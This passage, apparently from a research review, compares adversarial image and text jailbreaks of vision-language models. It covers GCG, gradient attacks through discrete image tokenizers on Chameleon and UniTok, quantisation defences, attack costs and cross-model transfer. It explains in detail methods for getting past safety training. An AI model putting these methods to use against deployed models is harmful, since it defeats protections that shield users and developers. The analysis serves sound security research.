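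Across all ten models, written words still triggered refusal more often than harmful pictures without words, at 87.5% against 65.3% on average. Models also refused harmless, unrelated typed questions 11% to 60% of the time when the image contained a written harmful request, compared with 1% to 6% without an image.

Li and colleagues also searched for individual neurons responsible for refusals. Using typed requests, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of all neurons, and suppressing them lowered refusal of similar requests by 9 to 33 points. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. This fits the idea that safety training acts mainly on text, and that it can act on a request written in a picture once the model reads the words. But a search for single neurons would miss a mechanism spread over many of them,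 and Li and colleagues think visual safety works that way.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with drawn requests than with typed ones, which text-based training can't explain. Their developers may have trained them to distrust instructions in images, but Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, report the opposite pattern for coded requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded 40.9% of the time as images and 10.7% as text. They conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to images. But a coded request can succeed only if the model decodes it, so the same gap could appear if Claude found the visual code easier to solve.

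## What changes when the model turns pictures into tokens too?

In an early-fusion model such as Meta's Chameleon, an attacker can still adjust the pixels in tiny steps, but the language model receives only tokens, as it does with text.

### Vector quantisation

The step that turns image vectors into tokens is vector quantisation, in a form that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced and later image tokenizers built on. An encoder turns the picture into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The tokenizer compares each one with the entries $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of a codebook and keeps only the number of the nearest:

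$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i - e_k\|$$

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each and the codebook has three entries: entry 1 at (0, 0), entry 2 at (1, 0) and entry 3 at (0, 1). An attacker gradually brightens the patch that shows the dog's ear:

| Change to the patch | Encoder's vector | Nearest entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.40, 0.10) | 1 |
| Small | (0.45, 0.10) | 1 |
| Slightly larger | (0.52, 0.10) | 2 |

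The small change has no effect on the language model, and the larger one switches the token. The loss is flat between switches, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is zero, and at a switch the gradient doesn't exist. Projected gradient descent therefore has no usable gradient for updating the pixels.

Chameleon's tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into 1,024 tokens. Its codebook has 8,192 entries of 256 numbers each, according to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024). Image and text tokens share one vocabulary, which *MoMa* (2024) puts at 65,536 entries. Each image token carries 13 bits, so the whole picture carries 13,312 bits, which is about 1/470 of what its pixels contain but still some 42 times as much as a text attack of twenty tokens.

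Quantisation also limits which inputs an attacker can get to the language model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Discrete Tokens*, point out that discrete tokens occupy a bounded space, while continuous vectors can drift into regions that training never covered. Their paper is about image generation, but the same holds for input. Whatever the picture, Chameleon's language model receives only embeddings that were used in training, though perhaps in an unusual order.

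These properties suggest that image tokens should make a model more robust. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes the tokens as invariant under small perturbations. Adding them to image classifiers improved robustness by up to 12% across seven benchmarks. However, an attacker can choose the perturbation most likely to change a token.

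### A differentiable stand-in for the tokenizer

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) made the first gradient-based image attacks on a model of this kind. They trained a small two-layer network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate Chameleon's quantisation step, and used it in place of that step during the search. The network is continuous, so gradients can pass from the model's answer back to the pixels. They built two versions of the shortcut.

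The embedding version turns each of the encoder's 1,024 vectors directly into a vector of 4,096 numbers in the language model's embedding space. It learned to approximate the embedding of the token that the real tokenizer would have picked, but its output doesn't have to equal any token's embedding.

The soft-choice version gives the model a weighted mixture of token embeddings, like Geisler and colleagues' relaxed text tokens. In the small example, the ear might become 60% entry 1, 30% entry 2 and 10% entry 3.

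After training, this second version usually put nearly all the weight on the correct token, so the gradients for the other tokens almost vanished. Rando and colleagues therefore divided the network's scores by a constant before converting them into weights, which spreads the weight more evenly. For example, scores of 8, 4 and 0 give weights of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. Dividing the scores by 4 first gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a small change to the picture can shift weight noticeably between tokens.

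### Putting the real tokenizer back

They made one picture for each of 80 requests that Chameleon should refuse, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. Then they tested the finished pictures twice, once with the stand-in still in place and once with the real tokenizer:

| Stand-in used in the search | Success with the stand-in | Success with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding version | 70.0% | 0.0% |
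| Soft-choice version | 71.3% | 47.5% |

With no attack, 2.5% of the requests succeeded, so the embedding version's pictures had no effect on the unmodified Chameleon. Only the right-hand column shows an attack someone could carry out by uploading a file, because an outsider can't install a stand-in inside the model. The success rates of around 70%, including those in the comparison with GCG, were measured on a modified Chameleon. The 47.5% is 38 successes out of 80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 58%.

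The attack succeeds less often once its vectors are rounded to real tokens, much as it does when an attacker rounds a freely optimised word embedding to a word. The search lowered the loss only at the vector it found, so there is no reason to expect a low loss at the nearest token. In Chameleon, this rounding happens at 1,024 positions at once. Success drops less with the soft-choice version, presumably because its vectors are always mixtures of real tokens. If the ear is 60% entry 1, rounding to entry 1 keeps the largest component.

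Images add a problem that words don't have. The real tokenizer chooses a token using the encoder's vector, not the stand-in's output, so its choice may differ from the stand-in's. The stand-in learned from ordinary pictures, and a search that can change pixels without limit may well produce a picture on which the two disagree. Rando and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so we can't separate the effects of bad rounding from those of the stand-in imitating the tokenizer badly.

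Van den Oord and colleagues ran into a related difficulty in 2017. When they trained a network from scratch with softened quantisation, the part that reconstructs the image learned to undo the softening, "so that no actual quantisation took place". An optimiser will use the information in the exact mixture if it can, and rounding then destroys that information.

An appendix by Rando and colleagues shows how much depends on the softness of the choice:

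| Softness | With the stand-in | With the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Slight | 25.6% | 24.4% |
| Moderate | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| Setting used in the main tests | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Stronger | 46.8% | 7.8% |
| Strongest | 25.6% | 0.0% |

Too little softening leaves the search without a useful gradient, while too much gives the model blends that resemble no single token, and few of those attacks still work after rounding. Restoring the tokenizer barely reduced attack success at the slight and moderate settings. The best setting did much better than its neighbours, but its 47.5% may be partly luck because it was picked from these six.

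### Searching with the real tokenizer in place

An attacker can run the real tokenizer throughout the attack, not just at the end. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already taken this approach against defences for image classifiers that included steps without a gradient. Their method runs the real step on the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and uses a continuous approximation only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The loss is therefore exact, and only the direction of the attacker's next update is approximate. With this and related techniques, they completely broke six of nine recent defences and partly broke a seventh. One of the six, which replaced pixel values with discrete codes, fell to 0% accuracy.

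They also tried the approximation on both passes, and found it many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. Rando and colleagues cite this work as their inspiration, yet their approximation replaces the tokenizer on both passes. Their 0% and 47.5% may therefore reflect this choice more than Chameleon itself. Geisler and colleagues avoided the problem in text attacks by testing the rounded text after every step.

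The simplest backward approximation is to pretend that quantisation does nothing. Van den Oord and colleagues trained their tokenizer this way, copying the gradient at the chosen entry straight to the encoder's vector. Suppose the gradient at entry 1 indicates that raising the first coordinate would lower the loss. The attacker then changes the pixels so that the first coordinate of the encoder's vector rises from 0.40 to 0.45, which leaves the token unchanged, and then to 0.52, which switches the token to entry 2. Like GCG's ranking of word swaps, this estimate can be wrong, but the attacker can correct it at the next step.

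In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) used this approximation to attack UniTok-MLLM, which combines the UniTok image tokenizer with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model's average accuracy on three sets of questions about photographs fell from 66.9% to 10.0% with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and to 6.4% with 4/255. Discrete tokens evidently gave this model little protection against changes too small to see.

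Another attack took less compute because it needed only the encoder. It pushed the vectors as far as possible from their original positions before quantisation, where the gradient is intact. With a budget of 2/255, it left accuracy at about 39%, averaged over the same three sets. The attack can also push the vectors towards those of another picture, as Shayegani and colleagues did with CLIP. In one example, the model gave a photograph of fruit a caption about a Samoyed, a breed of dog. When the attack also went through the language model, the outputs shown included fixed sentences unrelated to the picture. Bhagwatkar and colleagues show only a few such cases and give no success rates for them.

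Switching tokens turned out to be easy and often harmless. On a related model that represents each picture with 128 tokens, even failed attacks with a budget of 4/255 changed about 125 of them. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, looked for what makes the difference. One of their attacks pushed each vector across the boundary to another entry and then stopped. A second kept pushing. They tried both on a medical vision-language model, LLaVA-Med, with a tokenizer called MedITok and a budget of 8/255:

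| Change to the picture | Tokens switched | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the switch | about 100% | 98% |
| Keeps pushing | about 100% | 1% |

The second attack moved the vectors roughly twice as far and led the model to describe a photograph of a retina as the abdominal region. Random noise within the same budget changed 75% of the tokens but did no harm. The test used only 20 pictures from each of three collections, but that is enough to detect a difference as large as 98% versus 1%.

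In these results, the model's answer changes gradually as the vectors move through many cells, apparently because neighbouring entries in a real codebook have similar meanings. Switching a token therefore doesn't cause the sudden jump that the three-entry codebook suggests. A search over image tokens may be smoother than a search over words for this reason, although both inputs are discrete.

The type of tokenizer matters too. UniTok and MedITok describe each position with eight codes from eight codebooks, which makes their cells much finer than Chameleon's. Loughzali and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the quantised vectors and attacked them with the second method at 2/255. With MedITok, the AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.239, where 0.5 is chance. With a tokenizer that, like Chameleon's, has a single codebook, it fell only from 0.863 to 0.836. Coarse cells may offer some protection against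 an attack that ignores the task, but this comparison doesn't show whether they would protect against one that follows the language model's loss.

### Quantisation as a defence

*Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds vector quantisation to a LLaVA-type model to make it safer. An existing gradient attack with no limit on pixel changes succeeded on 73.8% of harmful requests against LLaVA-1.5 and on none against the quantised model. The attack's loss fell steadily on LLaVA-1.5. On the quantised model it levelled off after about 250 steps, and with a smaller step size it hardly moved. Zhao and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks and vector quantisation are fundamentally incompatible.

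The UniTok-MLLM results contradict that conclusion as a general claim. A weak search would also produce a loss that stops falling. Athalye and colleagues count it as a warning sign when an attack still fails with no limit on how much it may change the picture, since such an attack should always fool a classifier. The sign is less certain for a language model, because there may be no sequence of image tokens that makes it comply. But Zhao and colleagues took both of their gradient attacks from work on models with continuous image vectors, and an attack designed around the quantisation step would be a much better test.

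Loughzali and colleagues found that several of their retrained tokenizers seemed robust to adversarial images made against the original tokenizer, with AUCs of 0.858 to 0.996 for diagnoses from the reconstructed images. But when they attacked the retrained tokenizers directly, copying gradients past the quantisation step, the AUC fell to about zero for all three tokenizers with learned codebooks.

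Bhagwatkar and colleagues had more success training UniTok's encoder to give attacked pictures nearly the same vectors as the originals, a defence that doesn't depend on hiding the gradient. The best version answered 40.0% of questions correctly under attack at 4/255, compared with 6.4% before the training. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 66.9% to 57.5%.

### Which current models use discrete image tokens?

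Most vision-language models, including Qwen3.5, still receive continuous image vectors. Even for models that also generate pictures, many developers have moved away from Chameleon's approach. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes quantising images as the early method and combining discrete text with continuous images as a highly effective standard. *Unified Autoregressive Visual Generation and Understanding with Continuous Tokens* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's UniFluid puts text and continuous image tokens in one sequence partly to avoid the limits of quantisation. BAGEL (2025) uses one continuous representation for understanding pictures and another for producing them, according to *UniSpace* (2026).

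Discrete models have also continued to appear. Emu3.5 and LongCat-Next were mentioned earlier, and *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (2026) names two more, UGen and OneCAT. The *Kelix Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports that the company's fully discrete model matches continuous ones at understanding pictures, which would remove the main argument against image tokens. An existing language model can also be adapted to this design. *MoETok* (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to use discrete image tokens.

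Newer tokenizers are much finer than Chameleon's. UniTok's eight codes carry 96 bits per position instead of 13, and *UniWeTok* (2026) has a codebook of $2^{128}$ possible entries. With finer cells, the nearest entry tends to lie closer to the encoder's vector, so a picture found using a stand-in for the tokenizer would probably lose less of its effect on the real one. Rounding remains a problem even without a codebook. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) warns that saving an adversarial picture with whole-number pixel values can weaken or even break the attack, and it addresses this by imitating the rounding error during the search.

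Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between stand-in and real tokenizer on Emu3, Janus-Pro, Show-o or any later discrete model. The attack on UniTok-MLLM comes closest, but its success was measured by wrong answers to harmless questions, which are easier to cause than compliance with a request the model should refuse. Rando and colleagues asked for tests on newer models, partly because Chameleon is unusually cautious and often refuses harmless requests.

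## On the model it was built for, which works more reliably, an image attack or a text attack?

An image attack usually works better than the text attack GCG on the model it was built for. The advantage is very large when the attacker wants to dictate the exact output, but much smaller for jailbreaks, where text attacks sometimes work better. Carlini and colleagues' 2023 comparison on Vicuna overstates the difference because it used weaker text attacks than GCG.

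### Three tasks on one LLaVA model

Bailey and colleagues ran GCG on the same LLaVA model they had attacked with images, using the same training data. They added the 32 tokens it learned to the end of every user message and left the image input empty. Two of the three tasks were the fixed sentence described earlier and the template that could leak a private conversation. The third was a jailbreak, which they tested on 100 harmful requests not used to train the attacks, judging the answers by hand.

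| Attack | Fixed sentence | Template with user's message | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary photograph) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Image, up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, up to 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Image, up to 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| GCG | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

GCG produced the fixed sentence exactly 13.5% of the time, but most of its outputs contained the whole sentence followed by some wrong tokens. On average, an output was 12 single-character edits away from the target. Requiring an exact match makes sense if a stray character would break a web address, but GCG would have scored much higher on a looser test. It did fail on the template task, where its outputs averaged 94 edits from the target and often contained parts of the template without the user's message filled in properly.

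The jailbreak results are much closer. The best images succeeded on 92% of 100 requests, ten points more than GCG, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 19 points for the difference. That 92% is the highest result from several perturbation budgets, and at a budget of 4/255 the image attack did worse than GCG.

Images can do better than the 64% scored by the unlimited image, because an attacker with no limit could also use the image that scored 92%. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the lower score comes from overfitting. The search optimizes for the opening words of a compliant answer, and with enough freedom to change the image, it can find one that makes the model produce those words without carrying out the request.

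Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, saw the same failure on MiniGPT-4, which sometimes agreed to a request and then gave harmless advice. This failure also limits a claim in *FORCE* by Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), that optimised images have near-perfect success on the model they were made for. The claim is about right for making a model produce chosen words, but too strong for jailbreaks if the answer has to be useful.

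### One attack for many requests

Rando and colleagues compared image attacks with GCG, a text attack, on Chameleon. In one test, they built a separate attack for each of 80 test requests. In the other, which measured transfer across prompts, they trained a single attack on different requests and used it on all 80.

| How the attack was built | Image, embedding version | Image, soft-choice version | GCG |
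|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each test request | 70.0% | 71.3% | 63.8% |
| Once, on 1 other request | 31.3% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| Once, on 10 other requests | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Once, on 20 other requests | 72.5% | 51.3% | 46.3% |

For attacks built per request, the gap between 71.3% and 63.8% is six requests out of 80, which could easily be chance. These image figures were also all measured with the stand-in for the tokenizer in place. With the real tokenizer, the better version of the image attack fell to 47.5%, so GCG was the more reliable attack on an unmodified Chameleon.

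The lead on unseen requests, 72.5% against 50.0%, amounts to 18 requests and probably isn't due to chance. But it comes from the embedding version, whose per-request images all failed when the real tokenizer was restored. The soft-choice version, which still partly worked with the real tokenizer, was less than four points ahead of GCG. Rando and colleagues report no real-tokenizer results for the images trained to work on many requests.

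MiniGPT-4 is adapter-based and needs no stand-in, so Wang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner. They trained each attack on 66 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. They judged the answers by hand and counted only relevant, useful ones as successes. One of their images had the same goal as GCG:

| Attack | Training requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 37% |
| GCG | 68.2% | 50% |
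| Image with GCG's goal | 89.4% | 83% |

GCG's success rate fell 18 points on new requests, and the image's fell six. MiniGPT-4 complied with 37% of the new requests without an attack, so GCG added only 13 points, while the image added 46. I think this is stronger evidence than the Chameleon figures that images make better jailbreaks, though it comes from one weakly protected model.

Neither study explains why image attacks carry over to new requests better than text attacks do. One possibility is that a text search has to find a single token swap that helps with many requests, while an image search can combine thousands of small changes that each help with some of them.

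Someone who has the model's weights can also change its internal computation instead of the image or text. Rando and colleagues tried a published method that finds a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with refusing and subtracts it while the model runs. Using 20 training requests, the method succeeded on 81.3% of the test requests, more than any image or text did. It only works on a copy of the model that the attacker runs, whereas an attacker can send an image or text to someone else's copy.

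### What an attack costs

Rando and colleagues estimate that a successful image attack took about 400,000 token-operations and a successful GCG text attack about 1,060,000. A token-operation is the work of passing one token forward through the model. They count a backward pass as three times as much work as a forward pass.

An image step runs the model forward and backward once on 1,024 image tokens, which costs 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 operations. A GCG step runs the model forward on 512 candidate texts of 20 tokens each, and backward once:

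$$512 \times 20 + 3 \times 20 = 10{,}300$$

Both attacks needed around 100 steps to succeed, which comes to about 410,000 operations for the image attack and 1,030,000 for GCG, the text attack. The published figure for GCG is slightly higher because it includes 20,000 backward operations, although 20 tokens over 100 steps make only 2,000. With or without this error, GCG takes about 2.5 times as many operations as the image attack, which the paper rounds up to three.

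The estimate assumes that every token takes the same compute, and it counts only the tokens the attacker adds. For each candidate, GCG also has to process the rest of the conversation, except any part it can store and reuse. With 50 such tokens, a GCG step would take about eight times as much compute as a step of the image attack. The estimate also leaves out the image encoder and the training of the stand-in, which would add to the image attack's compute. *Claudini* counts a backward pass as twice a forward one, which would make the image attack take about 3.4 times less compute.

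Failed attempts also use compute. Searches ran for up to 500 steps for images and 200 for GCG, but these limits are almost equal in token-operations (2.05 and 2.06 million). An attacker who ran every search to the end would need about 2.9 million operations per successful image and 3.2 million per successful text. With the real tokenizer, a successful image would need 4.3 million, more than GCG.

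GCG is also a slow way to search for text. Geisler and colleagues' relaxation was up to ten times as fast, and a speedup that large would cancel the image attack's advantage if it held on Chameleon. The compute estimate therefore compares two particular methods, and is weak evidence about the least compute an attack through either input could need.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Researchers did not put equal work into the image and text attacks. Bailey and colleagues tried a range of settings for GCG and reported the best result. Rando and colleagues report this kind of tuning only for images. Changing the search's target text raised the success rate of one version of their image attack from 13.8% to 71.3%, a far larger difference than any they found between image attacks and GCG. They then used the same objective for GCG, though it may not be the best one for text.

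The image attacks also controlled more of the input than the text attacks. On Chameleon, the image attack controlled 1,024 tokens and the text attack 20. Bailey and colleagues gave their text attack 32 tokens because, they say, LLaVA turns an image into 32. That seems to be a mistake, since the patch sizes they report imply images 224 pixels wide, which LLaVA's encoder cuts into 16 × 16 = 256 patches, with a vector for each. In Wang and colleagues' tests the numbers were close, 32 image vectors against 20 text tokens, and the image attack still did much better. So the number of positions can't be the whole explanation, although each image vector also gives finer control than a token does.

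GCG may be the wrong text attack for tasks that a model has no reason to refuse. Someone who wants a fixed sentence can simply type an instruction to answer with it. Bailey and colleagues don't report how well this works, though their typed claim about the Eiffel Tower did beat every picture trained to imitate it. Their 13.5% result shows that GCG is bad at finding text that makes a model produce a chosen output, but not that text in general is bad at doing so.

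Automated judges add more uncertainty. Rando and colleagues used one model to detect unsafe answers and another to detect refusals. For GCG trained on ten requests, 50.0% of answers were labeled unsafe and 60.0% were labeled refusals. Unless one of these numbers is a misprint, at least a tenth received both labels.

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* reports success rates for a set of benchmark attacks under two judging methods. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5, the first method gave 16.1% and the second gave 3.8%. On LLaVA, the first gave 28.9% and the second gave 38.4%. Jain and colleagues call evaluation protocols in this field fragmented. A ten-point gap between two attacks is smaller than the 12.3-point gap between the two judging methods on Phi-3.5.

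### Newer models and stronger text attacks

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* also compares images with text on four models, three of them from 2024:

| Attack | Phi-3.5 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 18.5% |
| Ready-made GCG text | 26.6% | 23.7% | 40.1% | 33.2% |
| Image trained on one target answer | 20.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 43.2% |
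| Image trained on varied target answers | 93.4% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 87.3% |

The paper concludes that its images consistently beat the alternatives. The last row supports that, but the first kind of image did worse than the text on Phi-3.5. More importantly, the text was a general-purpose GCG string, while each image was made for the model under test. A GCG text made for each model would probably have done better. The two image rows differ only in the target answers, yet their results on Phi-3.5 differ by 73 points.

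In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of attack on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and typed instructions into robot movements. In simulation, the text attack, GCG, made the robot fail 79% of the time. An image patch that looked like an object in the scene made it fail 75% of the time, and a patch on the robot's arm made it fail 100% of the time.

However, any failure counted, and it is easy to make a robot fail. Random black and white specks led to an 85% failure rate and a string of junk code to 82%, so neither GCG nor the object patch beat simple noise. The comparison has only five trials per task and no failure rate without an attack, and the arm patch is the only result that clearly stands out.

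Text attacks have since improved beyond what these comparisons show. In *Claudini*, AI agents designed new attack methods, the best of which succeeded on 80% of test requests against an open OpenAI model that filters harmful messages, compared with 47.5% for the best of 33 older methods. An improvement of that size would more than erase the image attack's ten-point jailbreak lead on LLaVA.

The newer text methods' advantage might not carry over to Bailey and colleagues' LLaVA, though. In a test of forcing random tokens, the two best agent-designed methods had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, against 4.43 for GCG with its usual settings. But on Llama 2, the family that their LLaVA is built around, the two methods scored 4.17 and 4.49, no better than GCG's 4.15. Tuning GCG's settings lowered its loss on Llama 2 to 3.05. *Claudini* warns that comparisons with untuned methods can exaggerate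 progress, which also applies to comparisons between text and image attacks. Nobody seems to have compared these newer text methods with an image attack on the same model.

### Attacking both inputs at once

An attacker who controls the whole message can attack with an image and text together. Wang and colleagues optimized an image and a 20-token text jointly on MiniGPT-4. One backward pass computes the gradients for both, so the search can change the image at every step and occasionally swap a token. The token swaps kept lowering the loss even late in the search.

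The combined attack succeeded on 96% of new requests. Part of the improvement over the 83% for an image alone came from an extra first stage, which trained the picture to produce harmful text without any request. Separating the two changes gives:

| | Image only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first stage | 83% | 92% |
| With the first stage | 89% | 96% |

Adding text gained seven to nine points. With 100 requests, neither gain is conclusive alone, but the two agree. Two later papers also suggest that combining text and images helps. In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026), removing any one of the text part, the image part or the joint search weakened the attack. *Align is not Enough* (2025) improves an image and a text in turn, and reports that the image lets the attacker use a shorter text.

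Wang and colleagues also tested whether a second image would work as well as the text, using 40 other harmful instructions with five answers to each. Their results for the four categories work out to 73.5% overall for two images and 90.5% for an image with text, even though the second image occupied 32 positions and the text only 20.

With two images, the model often agreed to the request twice or stopped after agreeing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pictures outweighed the user's request, and that the model handled two pictures poorly because its training had paired one picture with one text. If the second explanation is right, a newer model trained on several pictures at a time might give a different result.

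## Which attacks still work on other models?

A gradient-based attack can work on a closed model such as GPT or Claude only if it transfers from an open one. In 2023, researchers had good reasons to expect adversarial images to transfer. They had known for years that such images transfer between image classifiers, and the first GCG attacks had transferred between chatbots. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GCG text built on Vicuna raised a score for harmful answers by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2.

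### Forty models and almost no transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of jailbreak images. It used more than 40 open models, most from a research collection called Prismatic. Prismatic's models combine a few vision encoders and language models in many ways, so an experimenter can change one part and keep the rest.

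Each image had to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. For a set $M$ of attacked models, the search minimised

$$L(x) = -\sum_{m \in M}\ \sum_{n} \log p_m(r_n \mid q_n,\, x)$$

where $q_n$ is a request, $r_n$ an answer that complies with it, and $p_m$ the probability that model $m$ assigns to that answer. Adding up the losses of several models forces one image to work on all of them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and useful the models' answers were.

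Schaeffer and colleagues used images to attack 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. The images had practically no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model. Changing the starting image or the set of training requests didn't help.

Attackers often improve transfer by building an attack on several models at once. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight models. On requests that weren't used to train it, each image worked on all eight models in its group but failed on every model outside the group. The search took about as many steps for eight models as for one and reached the same loss, so the extra seven models seem to have constrained the image very little.

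They then looked for easier cases, in which the second model was almost a copy of the first. The percentages in the table are average ratings, not shares of successful requests.

| Model that received the image | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | not stated | about 87.5% |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Same model, trained three times as long | about 30% | about 40% |
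| Same starting weights, two training stages instead of one | not stated | no transfer |

If the attacked model also started near 15%, the image kept between a third and three fifths of its effect after the model was trained on the extra data. After the longer training, it kept only about a sixth. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested intermediate versions of the longer-trained model and found that the effect declined steadily as training went on.

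The complete failure in the last row is harder to explain because both models started with the same encoder, language model and projector weights. One-stage training updates the projector and the language model together, whereas two-stage training first updates the projector alone, so the language model begins its own training with a different projector. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how the encoder's output enters the language model.

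One experiment did produce strong transfer. It used nine closely related models, and each image was built on eight of them and tested on the ninth. The image worked almost as well on the ninth model as any image could, except when the ninth was the two-stage model, on which it still failed.

This method is of little use against a closed model, because nobody outside the company has eight near-copies of it. It could matter more for a business that lightly retrains an open model and puts it on its website, because an attacker can download the original, make several slightly different versions and optimize one image against all of them. None of these experiments tested this attack on a deployed product, but the attack still partly transferred after extra training data, which suggests that keeping the retrained weights secret would offer limited protection.

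Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more elaborate searches.

### Other image attacks that failed to transfer

Bailey and colleagues found the same problem in 2023 with images that make a model answer everything with one fixed sentence. An image built on one of two models, LLaVA or BLIP-2, never worked on the other. A third image, built on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA, 80.6% on InstructBLIP and 0% on BLIP-2. They report that images carrying a false statement, like the one about the Eiffel Tower, also failed to transfer in informal tests.

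Despite the 0% on BLIP-2, the attack made some progress on that model. While the search ran on the other two models, the loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that loss is an average per token, the probability of each correct token rose from 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. Even at 5%, a ten-token sentence would come out right about once in ten trillion attempts, so a test that requires the exact sentence can't distinguish this progress from no effect.

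Rando and colleagues compared images with text directly. They built both kinds of attack on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, then tried them on the 30-billion-parameter version and on LLaVA-1.6, with the same 80 requests as before:

| Attack | Training requests | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Image, either version | 1, 10 or 20 | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 1 | 2.5% | 21.3% |
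| GCG | 10 | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| GCG | 20 | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the images gained 1.2 points, or one request, while the best GCG text gained 32.5 points, or 26 requests. But the three GCG results varied widely, and the text trained on 20 requests did slightly worse than no attack. Chameleon-30B refused nearly everything, and neither kind of attack had much success against it.

The embedding version's failure is no surprise, since its images had already stopped working on the original Chameleon once the real tokenizer was restored. The soft-choice version gives better evidence that the attack doesn't transfer. Its images for single requests still partly worked on the original Chameleon with the real tokenizer, but their success rate was 0% on Chameleon-30B and 10% on LLaVA-1.6.

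### How well does text transfer?

Gupta and colleagues tested text attacks on 16 Prismatic models, a collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had used mainly for image attacks. They built each GCG text on two models, using 25 harmful requests, and then tried it on the other 14 with no image in the input. The same text could succeed on every request with one of those 14 models and on none with another.

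Adversarial texts tended to work better on models whose language model came from the same family as the ones used to build the texts. The vision encoder made little or no visible difference, as expected, since there was no image to encode.

The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because several Prismatic models contain the same language model with different encoders. When the input has no image, two such models are in effect two retrained copies of one chatbot, so using the same text on both is only a mild test of transfer. Still, the image attacks didn't transfer even between models that shared a language model, an encoder or both.

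Text attacks also transfer less reliably than their reputation suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues were inspired mainly by the original GCG result, but they also cite a 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The 0% results of Gupta and colleagues and the 7.5% in Rando and colleagues' table fit that title. An attacker who tries several texts on several models has a fair chance of finding one that works, but can't rely on any particular text.

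### Have jailbreak images become transferable?

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* reports images that work across models. The experimenters built each image on three models and tested it on a fourth. On the three attacked models, success ranged from 24% to 96%. The next table gives the results on the fourth, with the paper's ready-made GCG text for comparison:

| Held-out model | No attack | Image, one target answer | Image, varied target answers | Ready-made GCG text |
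|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 40.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 31.4% | 32.2% | 33.2% |

The images had almost no effect on Phi-3.5, Llama 3.2 or Qwen2-VL. The paper accurately describes a "transferability trend for Llava model", but its abstract and discussion claim more broadly that one image can generalise to several architectures, which success on one model out of four doesn't support.

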